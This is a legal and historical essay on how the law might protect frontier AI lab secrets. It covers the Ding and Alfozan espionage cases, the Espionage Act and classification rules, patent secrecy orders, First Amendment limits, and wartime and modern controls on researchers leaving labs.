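Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and began taking documents three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors. The documents described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models in its data centres, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said he copied the text into the Notes app on his Apple computer and then saved it as PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*.

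A grand jury indicted the former Google worker in March 2024, and prosecutors added charges in February 2025. They sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. His lawyers told the jury that the documents were not trade secrets, and the jury had to mark on its verdict form which ones were. The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts on January 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

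On August 20, less than seven months after that verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out half of it. He acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage and let the theft convictions stand. Chhabria had earlier ruled that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, and Chhabria found that no rational jury could have been sure of that.

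Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give it any secrets. At most, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors had told the jury that the copying ended that April. But they also charged him with possessing the secrets, which he could have continued to do into the autumn, so the dates probably don't fully explain the acquittal.

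Ding had applied to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, and his application said his company's product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of international standard, according to the Justice Department. The jury understandably took that as intent to benefit the government. Chhabria's narrower reading still seems right as a matter of law, since plenty of people tell a public funder that their start-up will be good for the country. Under that reading, someone who takes a lab's secrets to a private Chinese company may face only the theft charge. It would be hard to prove what the Chinese government gets from the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.

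On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each of the seven remaining counts had carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

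A year in prison is a serious punishment for an engineer who might otherwise have had a long career at Google, but it looks like a weak deterrent to someone whom a foreign lab has offered several million dollars. One case is limited evidence, though, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A competent thief who sold a complete set of frontier model weights might well get a much longer sentence.

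The case was also slow, taking thirty months from the first indictment to the sentence, longer than the Army needed to build its whole security organization. Another economic espionage case, over Du Pont's secrets for making a white pigment, lasted fifteen years. It ended in July 2026, when the Justice Department permanently dropped charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

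### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The OpenAI case is much less settled, and most of what follows is allegation. On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance devices found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Someone had covered it with a small piece of toilet paper. The company called the FBI, as Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*.

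The FBI says Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI in 2025, planted the device. He allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and encrypt a recorder, and looked up where the company's leaders held their meetings. Security cameras filmed him checking behind the television on October 5, after the device was gone. OpenAI worked with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disturbing the investigation, and says it restricted his access in the meantime. Agents arrested him on October 9.

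Prosecutors charged him under wiretapping law with unlawfully intercepting communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge suits a prosecutor who needs to move quickly, because he has to prove that the defendant deliberately recorded other people's conversations, but not that they contained a trade secret or that any foreign government stood to benefit. OpenAI need not explain to a jury what its executives were discussing. However, the charge depends on the bug. An employee who attended the same meeting and later repeated it from memory to a rival would not have intercepted anything.

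The FBI has considered more serious charges. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that investigators were looking at economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and at whether Alfozan gathered information to offer to the Saudi government without having been recruited. Prosecutors say he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a national AI project. He apparently meant to stay at OpenAI until his shares vested (became his to keep). Prosecutors also say he had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave after his arrest. His lawyers say that the official is a relative by marriage, that no military money was involved, and that Alfozan often buys one-way tickets.

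At first Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On November 24 Tse set bond at $1 million, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to put up half and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

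Alfozan's defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they asked the court the next day to put him back in custody, and that a judge was due to hear the request on December 3. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage.

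Nobody has yet proved that Alfozan planted the device, that he wanted the recordings for anyone else, or that any recordings left the building. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Still, a thief can learn about unreleased capabilities and plans from executives' conversations without accessing the weights.

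### Could the Espionage Act already cover model weights?

Prosecutors did not bring Espionage Act charges in either case, but that doesn't prove they couldn't have. Ding took chip and software documents, and nobody has accused Alfozan of taking weights. Suppose instead that an employee copied the weights of a frontier model that no government owns or has classified, and gave them to a foreign intelligence service.

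The argument for using the Act starts with its wording, which protects information "relating to the national defense" and isn't limited to classified or government-owned information. The Supreme Court read that phrase broadly in *Gorin*. A model that can find security flaws in every major operating system, as Claude Mythos Preview did, has military uses, and the Pentagon has bought frontier models for national security work. A prosecutor could call an intelligence official to explain what a hostile state would do with the weights. A thief who gave them directly to a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to deny having reason to believe they would help a foreign nation.

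Private ownership is not an obvious obstacle either. The Act's list of protected places includes factories where private firms make or develop war materials under contract with the United States. In a war or national emergency, the president can also designate other sites as prohibited places if they hold something prepared for the armed forces. The Act would therefore more plausibly cover weights that a lab trained specially for the military than the weights behind an ordinary chatbot.

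But several courts have read "closely held" to mean closely held by the government. A lab guards its weights for commercial reasons. It decides which employees can see them, may rent computers from another company to run them, and sells the model's answers to the public. *Heine* also concerned a private industry with obvious military importance, and Hand gave weight to the armed forces not having tried to withhold the information. A defence lawyer would draw the comparison, though it isn't exact, because the weights are much better protected than anything Heine collected.

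The words "not entitled to receive it" cause a further problem. Government rules settle who is entitled to a classified document, but a company's file is covered only by the company's own rules. If those rules counted, a private firm could decide who goes to prison for ten years by changing its access policy. Courts also dislike criminal laws that are unclear about what they prohibit, and an engineer with an unclassified file has had no official notice that it is a defence secret. The spying offence in section 794 avoids this problem because it depends on delivery to a foreign government or its agent, not on who is entitled.

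The defence could also argue that Congress would have had less reason to write section 1831 in 1996 if the Espionage Act already covered valuable company secrets that foreign governments wanted. This argument is fair for ordinary commercial secrets but weaker for a model with serious military capabilities, because the same information can fall under both laws.

No court has decided the question. The government's chances look reasonable if someone delivers the weights of a militarily important model to a foreign state, especially if officials had already asked the lab to keep them secret. They look poor if an employee takes a training method to another company or tells a reporter what a model can do. Whistleblower protections may further complicate a case about disclosure to a reporter. Prosecutors would probably bring a trade-secret charge if one were available rather than test the Espionage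 Act theory, so the question could stay open for a long time. Meanwhile, a lab's security officer can tell a careless employee that the Act might apply, as his wartime counterpart did, but the employee's lawyer would have substantial arguments against it.

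## Who may declare information secret?

Classification would settle much of that argument, because an engineer who has signed for a document marked "Secret" can hardly claim that nobody told him it mattered to national defense. If his employer has stamped a file "confidential", he knows only that the employer wants it kept private.

### What the government's stamp does

A secrecy marking has to rest on a statute or an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The duties it carries apply wherever the information goes. During the war, the same rules bound a Du Pont manager, an Army captain and a physicist in Chicago, who had three different employers. A lab has to impose the same duties through separate contracts that reach down to its cloud supplier's subcontractors.

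Classification also brings rules about safes, separate computer networks and who may open what. Since 1994 a federal statute, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), has required a background investigation before people in the executive branch get access to classified information. A government employee or contractor who knowingly takes classified papers home to keep them can go to prison for up to five years, even if he never shows them to anyone. Someone who loses his clearance also can't do secret work for any other employer, whereas a researcher whom OpenAI dismisses for carelessness can start at a competitor the following month.

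A lab can buy the same safes, but it can't make one dismissal count everywhere else.

Classification also has drawbacks, because compartmentalization came with it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) quotes the physicist Leo Szilard telling the Senate in 1945 how compartmentalization affected one method of enriching uranium. The Navy had a pilot plant, and according to Szilard the Army built its own plant at Oak Ridge only because at least two scientists broke the rules and told Oppenheimer's people about the Navy's. An Army representative said the Oak Ridge plant had shortened the war by a week. Szilard wasn't a neutral witness, since he hated compartmentalization, and he had no part in the episode. But Groves had known of the Navy's plant since December 1942, and the project didn't use the method until 1944.

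### From a presidential order to an act of Congress

The legal basis for military secrecy was rather limited at first. A 1938 law made it a crime to photograph or sketch military installations and equipment that the president had designated as vital. In March 1940 Roosevelt used that law to issue Executive Order 8381, which protected official papers that the Army or Navy had marked secret, confidential or restricted. The Army's detailed rules were in Army Regulation 380-5.

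That August the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush ran, adopted the services' rules for its civilian scientists. Whoever wrote a paper gave it a provisional marking, and the committee's secretary decided the final one. Quist thinks the scientists in charge also imposed strict compartmentalization to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Groves later inherited those rules, enforced them and perhaps tightened them. The Manhattan Project then extended the system to many employees of private companies and universities, which no American secrecy programme had done before.

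After the war, many members of Congress doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough to protect atomic information, and in early 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had been collecting it in the United States and Canada. Senator McMahon's first draft of a new law would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. But nobody could find the line between the two, which one witness said ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore controlled nearly all atomic information.

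According to Quist, that Act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes that set up a programme for restricting information. The rest of the classification system is still based on presidential orders. President Truman extended it from the military to civilian agencies in 1951, and later presidents have rewritten the rules several times.

### The present rule

The current order is Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued under President Obama in December 2009. An official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

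1. The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they designate have it.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls within one of the order's categories.
4. The official decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

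Frontier AI would meet the subject-matter requirement with little difficulty. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage a hostile state could do with a model that breaks into computers.

A lab's weights and training methods fail the second condition because the lab owns them and made them for itself. They aren't under the government's "control" either, because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or its successor, to regulate access to it, and no agency originated Claude or GPT. Anthropic's chief executive therefore can't classify his company's work because he has no classification authority, but the Secretary of War, who has it, can't classify the work either because it isn't the government's.

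A president could delete the second condition, since it exists only in an executive order. But this probably wouldn't achieve much, because executive orders mainly bind the executive branch, and a lab that had never signed a secrecy agreement would ask which law required it to obey.

The government can classify its own findings. A June 2026 White House order on frontier models directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the models' cyber capabilities. An official could then go to prison for leaking a test result, even if the lab's own staff had run a similar test and were free to discuss what they found.

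The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, so a lab can't ask them to classify a method just to keep it from rivals. Officials also may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security, and they should not classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* notes.

### Work done for the government

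The most common exception is a contract. If the Pentagon pays a lab to build something, the result is information produced for the government, and the Pentagon can tell the lab which parts to treat as secret. If the lab trains a version of its model on classified intelligence reports, the new weights would almost certainly be classified, because someone might be able to extract the reports from them. The original commercial model and the methods used to train it would remain unclassified.

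A lab could also sell its weights to the government outright, or agree to let an agency control them. Either arrangement would satisfy the second condition, but both require the lab's consent and would be hard to combine with selling the same model to millions of people.

Federal policy is that government-funded university research should be either classified or unrestricted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*. However, the report also describes a growing number of in-between controls since 2001.

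### Nuclear weapons information

Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret without any official declaring it so. The 1954 Act defines it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium or enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. People in the field call this data "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the government doesn't own it. A private person without a clearance can therefore create Restricted Data and have no right to possess it.

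The government has used this power on private firms, usually by request. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission allowed four companies to do private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, then asked them to stop, and they did.

Since 1998 the rules have required the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary to determine personally, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such determination, in June 2001, covered a laser process for separating isotopes. Quist also points out a gap in the "born classified" idea. Research on new ways of separating isotopes can stay unclassified until it shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material, so he describes it as classified at "adolescence".

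Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb may be Restricted Data, even if the model put it together entirely from public sources. They suggest that perhaps only the answers are secret if the model is closed, since its owner can filter them. The weights of an open model, which anybody can download, may themselves be secret if users can extract the nuclear information from them. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break it, so the government could in principle block a model's release.

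Zhang and Henderson think a developer would quite likely be liable, which seems too confident. The offence requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. They argue that labs' own published warnings about nuclear risks supply the evidence. But a lab that published a warning and then spent money on filters has a decent answer, at least if the filters mostly work.

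Restricted Data rules are mostly a burden for a lab with secrets to protect. They can require the lab to keep a bomb design from its customers, but they don't protect the training method that made its model capable of producing the design.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The remaining exception can reach an invention that a private company made with its own money, for purposes that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Congress first allowed secrecy orders on patents in 1917, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime version permanent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, sets out the procedure:

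1. The inventor files a patent application. It has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which is why the government worries.
2. Screeners at the Patent Office compare it with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret, but the 1971 edition included solar generators, inflatable rafts and noise devices for psychological warfare.
3. If the application matches, the office sends it to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy.
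4. If the head of that agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. He has no choice, according to the Federal Register (2025).
5. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts, and neither he nor anyone else who knows of the invention may disclose it. In peacetime the government has to renew the order every year, and it can do so indefinitely.

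An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose his patent rights and face a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. He can ask the government to lift the order, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though he may never learn why officials thought the invention dangerous. He can also claim compensation, but a House committee called this right "more illusory than real" in 1980. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page lists a rare success, in which two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000. It also says that the mildest orders only ban exports and still allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes.

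The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. A recorded talk, *Your patent sucks*, gives a later total of 6,543. New orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in fiscal 2024, nearly half of them at the Navy's request. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which looks out of date given these numbers.

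Very few of these orders are imposed on private inventors. The Patent Office calls those "John Doe" orders, and it counted 25 in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. According to the talk, there were 18 in 2025.

An AI lab can avoid secrecy orders by keeping a training method as a trade secret, because then no patent application reaches the screeners. If its researchers publish the method first and apply for a patent within a year, which American patent law allows, any secrecy order comes after the method is public. Secrecy orders might occasionally cover a new chip design that somebody wants to patent, but they are close to useless for protecting algorithmic secrets.

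### Could Congress make AI research secret from birth?

Congress could try to pass a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that makes AI research above some level of capability secret from the moment someone does it. An agency almost certainly couldn't do this on its own, because courts now expect Congress to decide questions that important explicitly.

By the time the 1946 law passed, the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and controlled everything from mining uranium to making the bombs. Almost all atomic information already came from classified projects, so the law mainly confirmed existing practice. An AI law would lack that advantage, because AI research happens in companies, universities and homes in many countries, and most of the people doing it have no clearance. Thousands of engineers could lose the right to read their own code on the day the law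 took effect. A threshold like the one for isotope separation would be less drastic, but someone would have to decide when a method had become dangerous, possibly before anyone had run it at large scale.

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle to a government order that forbids speech in advance. Such an order is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Those words come from a concurring opinion, but later judges have used them as a test.

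The government has only once gone to court to enforce the born-secret rule against a private party that refused to comply. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no clearance, had worked this out from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time.

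Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in *United States v. The Progressive*. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, from technical information about a weapon, and pointed out that this time Congress had authorized the injunction by statute. He also thought that wrongly silencing the magazine would deprive it of an important right for a while, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

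The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

Supporters of an AI version can say that a court has upheld the idea once, for the same kind of reason they would give. But the precedent is weak, because a single trial judge's ruling binds no other court and the hydrogen bomb's destructive power was already well known by 1979. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, yet in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they concede that a court would want hard evidence of harm and that there was not yet a comparable demonstration for AI. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in every major operating system makes the danger less speculative than it was when they wrote.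 It still falls far short of proving that disclosing one unpublished training method would certainly cause immediate and irreparable damage.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for releasing models to do better in court than a ban on sharing research. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Licensing would let the government stop a company from putting a dangerous model on the internet, but not stop an employee from describing how the company made it.

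The government has a stronger legal case for enforcing secrecy against people who have agreed to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement and awarded the government the profits from his book, although the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information. A law that offered labs money or computing power in return for such agreements would be much easier to defend than one that imposed secrecy on everyone.

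### Are algorithms and weights speech?

Much depends on whether the First Amendment covers what a lab makes, and the closest cases are about encryption. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon, so publishing it could require an export licence. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court held that his source code (the text a programmer writes) was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide, so the opinion is not binding.

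Two other appeals courts reached a similar view but left the government more room to regulate. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as partly speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at the unlocking.

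Mark and Scher use these cases to argue that an AI lab's training algorithms are probably protected speech, but its model weights probably are not. People write algorithms, read them, argue about them and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads, and they instruct a machine much as object code does (the version of a program that a computer runs). Mark and Scher admit that a company's algorithms may get less protection than an academic's.

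The line is appealing but a bit too simple. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel said it was expressing no opinion on the question because Snuffle didn't involve any. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit remarked that a novel written in object code would have the same protection as one in English.

Model weights can be speech even if nobody reads them directly, just as a film is speech though nobody reads the bytes of the video file. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine and build on them, which is a way of communicating a result. The Supreme Court has also been willing to treat data as speech, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records. A law against certain weights because of what the model might tell people looks like a law about content, which courts examine more strictly.

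Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a court could uphold limits on distributing a training script because of what the code does when it runs, even though people can also read it. That reasoning applies much less well to an engineer explaining the underlying algorithm to a colleague, because a computer can't run the explanation.

The distinction seems more right than wrong. A judge would probably let the government restrict a file of weights more readily than a conversation about training. This is a problem for anyone who wants wartime secrecy, because the government would have the most power to restrict weights, which locks and access controls already protect best, and the least power to restrict algorithmic secrets, which people carry out in their heads.

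A court challenge to a born-secret law would probably come from a professor who had independently discovered a lab's method, or from an engineer who had left the lab for another company and wanted to use what he knew. A lab that wanted its methods kept secret wouldn't challenge the law.

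## Could people be stopped from leaving?

An engineer who joins a competitor takes his old lab's methods with him, and in the United States he can usually leave whenever he likes. The wartime government couldn't simply forbid civilians to quit either, but it could deter them through the draft and through rules on who might hire them next.

### The draft board and the release

Congress introduced compulsory military service in September 1940, and thousands of local boards of civilian volunteers chose whom to call up. A draft deferment postponed a man's service because his civilian job mattered to the war. It worked like this:

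1. The employer asked the local board for the deferment, explaining what the man did and why he was hard to replace.
2. The board granted it for a limited period, normally no more than six months, after which the employer had to ask again.
3. If the man left, the reason for the deferment disappeared and the board could call him up.

A young physicist who disliked his laboratory could resign, but he might then be drafted into the infantry. This threat did not apply to women, men the Army considered unfit, or, from the end of 1942, men aged 38 and over.

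Secrecy made deferments harder to get. Some draft boards suspected that young men with vaguely described jobs were dodging service, and officials had to persuade the boards without explaining the project. One early request, sent to a Selective Service director in Missouri, described a man as a cyclotron engineer (a cyclotron accelerates charged particles) at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, working on one of the government's most important research projects. A spy could have learned a good deal by collecting enough of these letters.

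The War Manpower Commission, which Roosevelt set up in April 1942 to allocate civilian labour, restricted movement between jobs more directly. Under its local plans, a worker in an essential industry needed a release, called a statement of availability, before another employer could hire him. He could get one from his employer or from the government's employment service, for instance if his job didn't use his skills. If he quit without one, other employers covered by the plan generally couldn't hire him for 60 days. *Victory*, the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, reported in 1943 that deferments were ending in non-war jobs and that workers were being held to essential ones.

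The rule worked mainly by restricting the new employer. Nobody had to force a welder to return to his shipyard if no other shipyard would hire him. Roosevelt asked Congress in January 1944 for a national service law that would have let the government assign civilians to jobs, but Congress never passed it.

### How many left anyway

These controls did not stop Manhattan Project workers from leaving. Turnover was high well beyond Hanford's construction crews, probably averaging about 17% a month across the whole project. Roughly 13 people resigned for every ten their employers dismissed. In 1944 the construction company J. A. Jones held a "Stay on the job" rally for its workers at Oak Ridge, which suggests that they were able to leave.

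Some senior scientists left too. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules, and went back to the electrical company Westinghouse.

The turnover seriously disrupted construction schedules but was a much smaller problem for secrecy. Because of compartmentalization, a carpenter who left Hanford could reveal little beyond what people in the nearest town already knew, which was that the government was building something enormous in the desert. At an AI lab, the people other companies most want to hire are often those who know the most, so a much lower rate of departure can do more damage to secrecy.

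The wartime controls on jobs were mainly a way to get enough labour to the right factories, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the government kept the bomb secret by stopping people from leaving their jobs.

### Scientists as soldiers

The Army had much firmer control over technicians it had drafted. On May 22, 1943, it formed the Special Engineer Detachment with 334 men, according to Y-12, the former uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The Detachment took in soldiers with scientific or technical training, along with mechanics, machinists and electronics technicians. Most were draftees, according to the Nuclear Museum.

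The Detachment's men began to reach Los Alamos in October, according to *Scientists in uniform*, a history of the unit. Nearly 475 had arrived by the end of 1943, and about 29% of the Detachment's men held college degrees, according to LANL, the present-day Los Alamos laboratory. Their number peaked at about 1,800 in 1945. At the height of the war effort, 42% of workers at Los Alamos wore an Army uniform.

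Bacher and Rabi had kept the senior scientists out of uniform, but the laboratory still became partly military because the Army could send in junior staff who had no choice. These men did real scientific work, many of them directly with the civilian researchers, and those with white badges could enter the most restricted areas. The Army excused the men from drill.

A private's basic pay was $50 a month. He couldn't bargain for more by threatening to join another laboratory, and he faced a court-martial if he walked out. This was extremely useful to a project short of machinists. Orders could keep a man at work, but they didn't make him loyal or control what he said on leave. One of the Detachment's machinists, David Greenglass, was a Soviet spy.

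A private lab has nothing like the Detachment. The government's power to draft people lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to pass a law to revive it.

### The draft used against a suspect

The Army could also use the draft to remove someone. Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist, came to Berkeley in 1940 and joined the scientists around Oppenheimer. He became involved with the local Communist Party and worked to organize a branch of a union for engineers, chemists and technicians. The FBI was already watching the university's Radiation Laboratory, and security officers also worried about his friendship with Joseph Weinberg, a physicist they suspected of spying. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps made sure he was drafted.

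The museum also writes that Lomanitz was never offered a position on the Manhattan Project, which seems wrong, or at least misleading. The summary of an oral history that Mullet recorded with him for the American Institute of Physics describes him as working on the production of atomic weapons at the Radiation Laboratory. It adds that Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory, tried to get him a deferment, but the Army drafted him in 1943 anyway. Security officers could evidently overrule even two of the project's most important scientists.

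For those officers, the draft had large advantages over a prosecution or an open dismissal. They didn't have to prove that Lomanitz had passed on a secret or show him their evidence. They didn't even have to admit that they suspected him, because millions of other young men were getting the same notice. The Army could then decide where he lived and read his mail. A man dismissed for disloyalty would have gone back to his friends resentful and able to tell them everything he knew.

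The case also shows why people should be wary of such a power. Nobody ever charged Lomanitz with espionage. He lost his job over his politics and union work, without a hearing where he could respond. In 1950 a grand jury indicted him for contempt of Congress over his appearance before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Although the court found him not guilty, universities blacklisted him.

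### A job that either side can end

Most American employment is "at will", which means either side can end it at any time, without giving a reason and usually without notice. A researcher can resign one day and start somewhere else the next. A fixed-term contract wouldn't change this much, because American courts may award damages for leaving early but don't order people to keep working.

Outside California, employers often use non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all of these clauses since 1872. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024, the state has also treated a non-compete as void no matter where the employee signed it, and has made it unlawful for an employer to try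 to enforce one.

The obvious ways round the ban don't work well either:

- **Cancelling benefits.** In 1965 California's Supreme Court refused to let a company stop a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor.
- **Suing over what he knows.** Judges in some states can keep a person out of a job in which he would "inevitably" use his old employer's secrets, but California courts have rejected that idea. The 2016 federal trade-secret statute also forbids an order that stops someone from taking a job. A judge can put conditions on the new job, but only on evidence of a threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.
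- **Agreeing not to hire each other's staff.** Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had agreements of this kind. The Justice Department forced them to stop in 2010, and the four companies later paid their employees $415 million to settle a lawsuit.

During the Second World War, the War Manpower Commission told employers not to take each other's workers. This was lawful because the government did it. If the frontier labs made the same arrangement privately, even for the sake of security, they would probably be breaking antitrust law.

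Britain gives employers more power to restrict departing staff. Senior staff often have to give three or six months' notice, and the employer can put them on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home until the notice period ends. British courts will also enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. London-based Google DeepMind has held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months to a year.

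A year-long British non-compete might protect algorithmic secrets better than a permanent confidentiality clause. The researcher still remembers everything when the year ends, but his knowledge of the next model's training plan may be of little use by then, because the model will be on sale. The non-compete also keeps a good researcher idle for a year, and a lab that relies on it will lose some applicants to California. The British government has consulted on limiting or banning such clauses.

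### Who moved, and for how much

The labs often hire from each other. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic the same week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had important roles in developing Gemini, followed Jumper to Anthropic within days, according to Ammon News' *AI researchers continue to leave Google for its rivals* (2026).

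Shazeer left Google in 2021 and started a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google later made a deal with the company worth about $2.7 billion, partly to bring him back to work on Gemini. He stayed less than two years, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese account of the departures.

The sums individuals receive are harder to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, and Meta's managers replied that only a few very senior people had received offers that large. Altman also said none of his best people had accepted, but several well-known OpenAI researchers joined Meta within weeks.

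Chinese labs have the same problem, though the sums are smaller. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's big internet companies in a year, and that the best-paid specialists now get up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) annually. Nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

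### What leaves with a researcher

Files are the easiest thing for a lab to protect. A contract can require a departing employee to return every document, the lab can search its logs for unusual copying, and taking files can be a crime, as it was in Ding's case.

A researcher also remembers specific secrets, such as the mixture of data in a training run or a trick that made it stable. Confidentiality contracts and trade-secret law both cover these, but the old employer has to find out that the researcher used them, and the competitor has the evidence. Even if both labs use the same trick, they may well have come up with it independently if they have similar staff who read the same papers.

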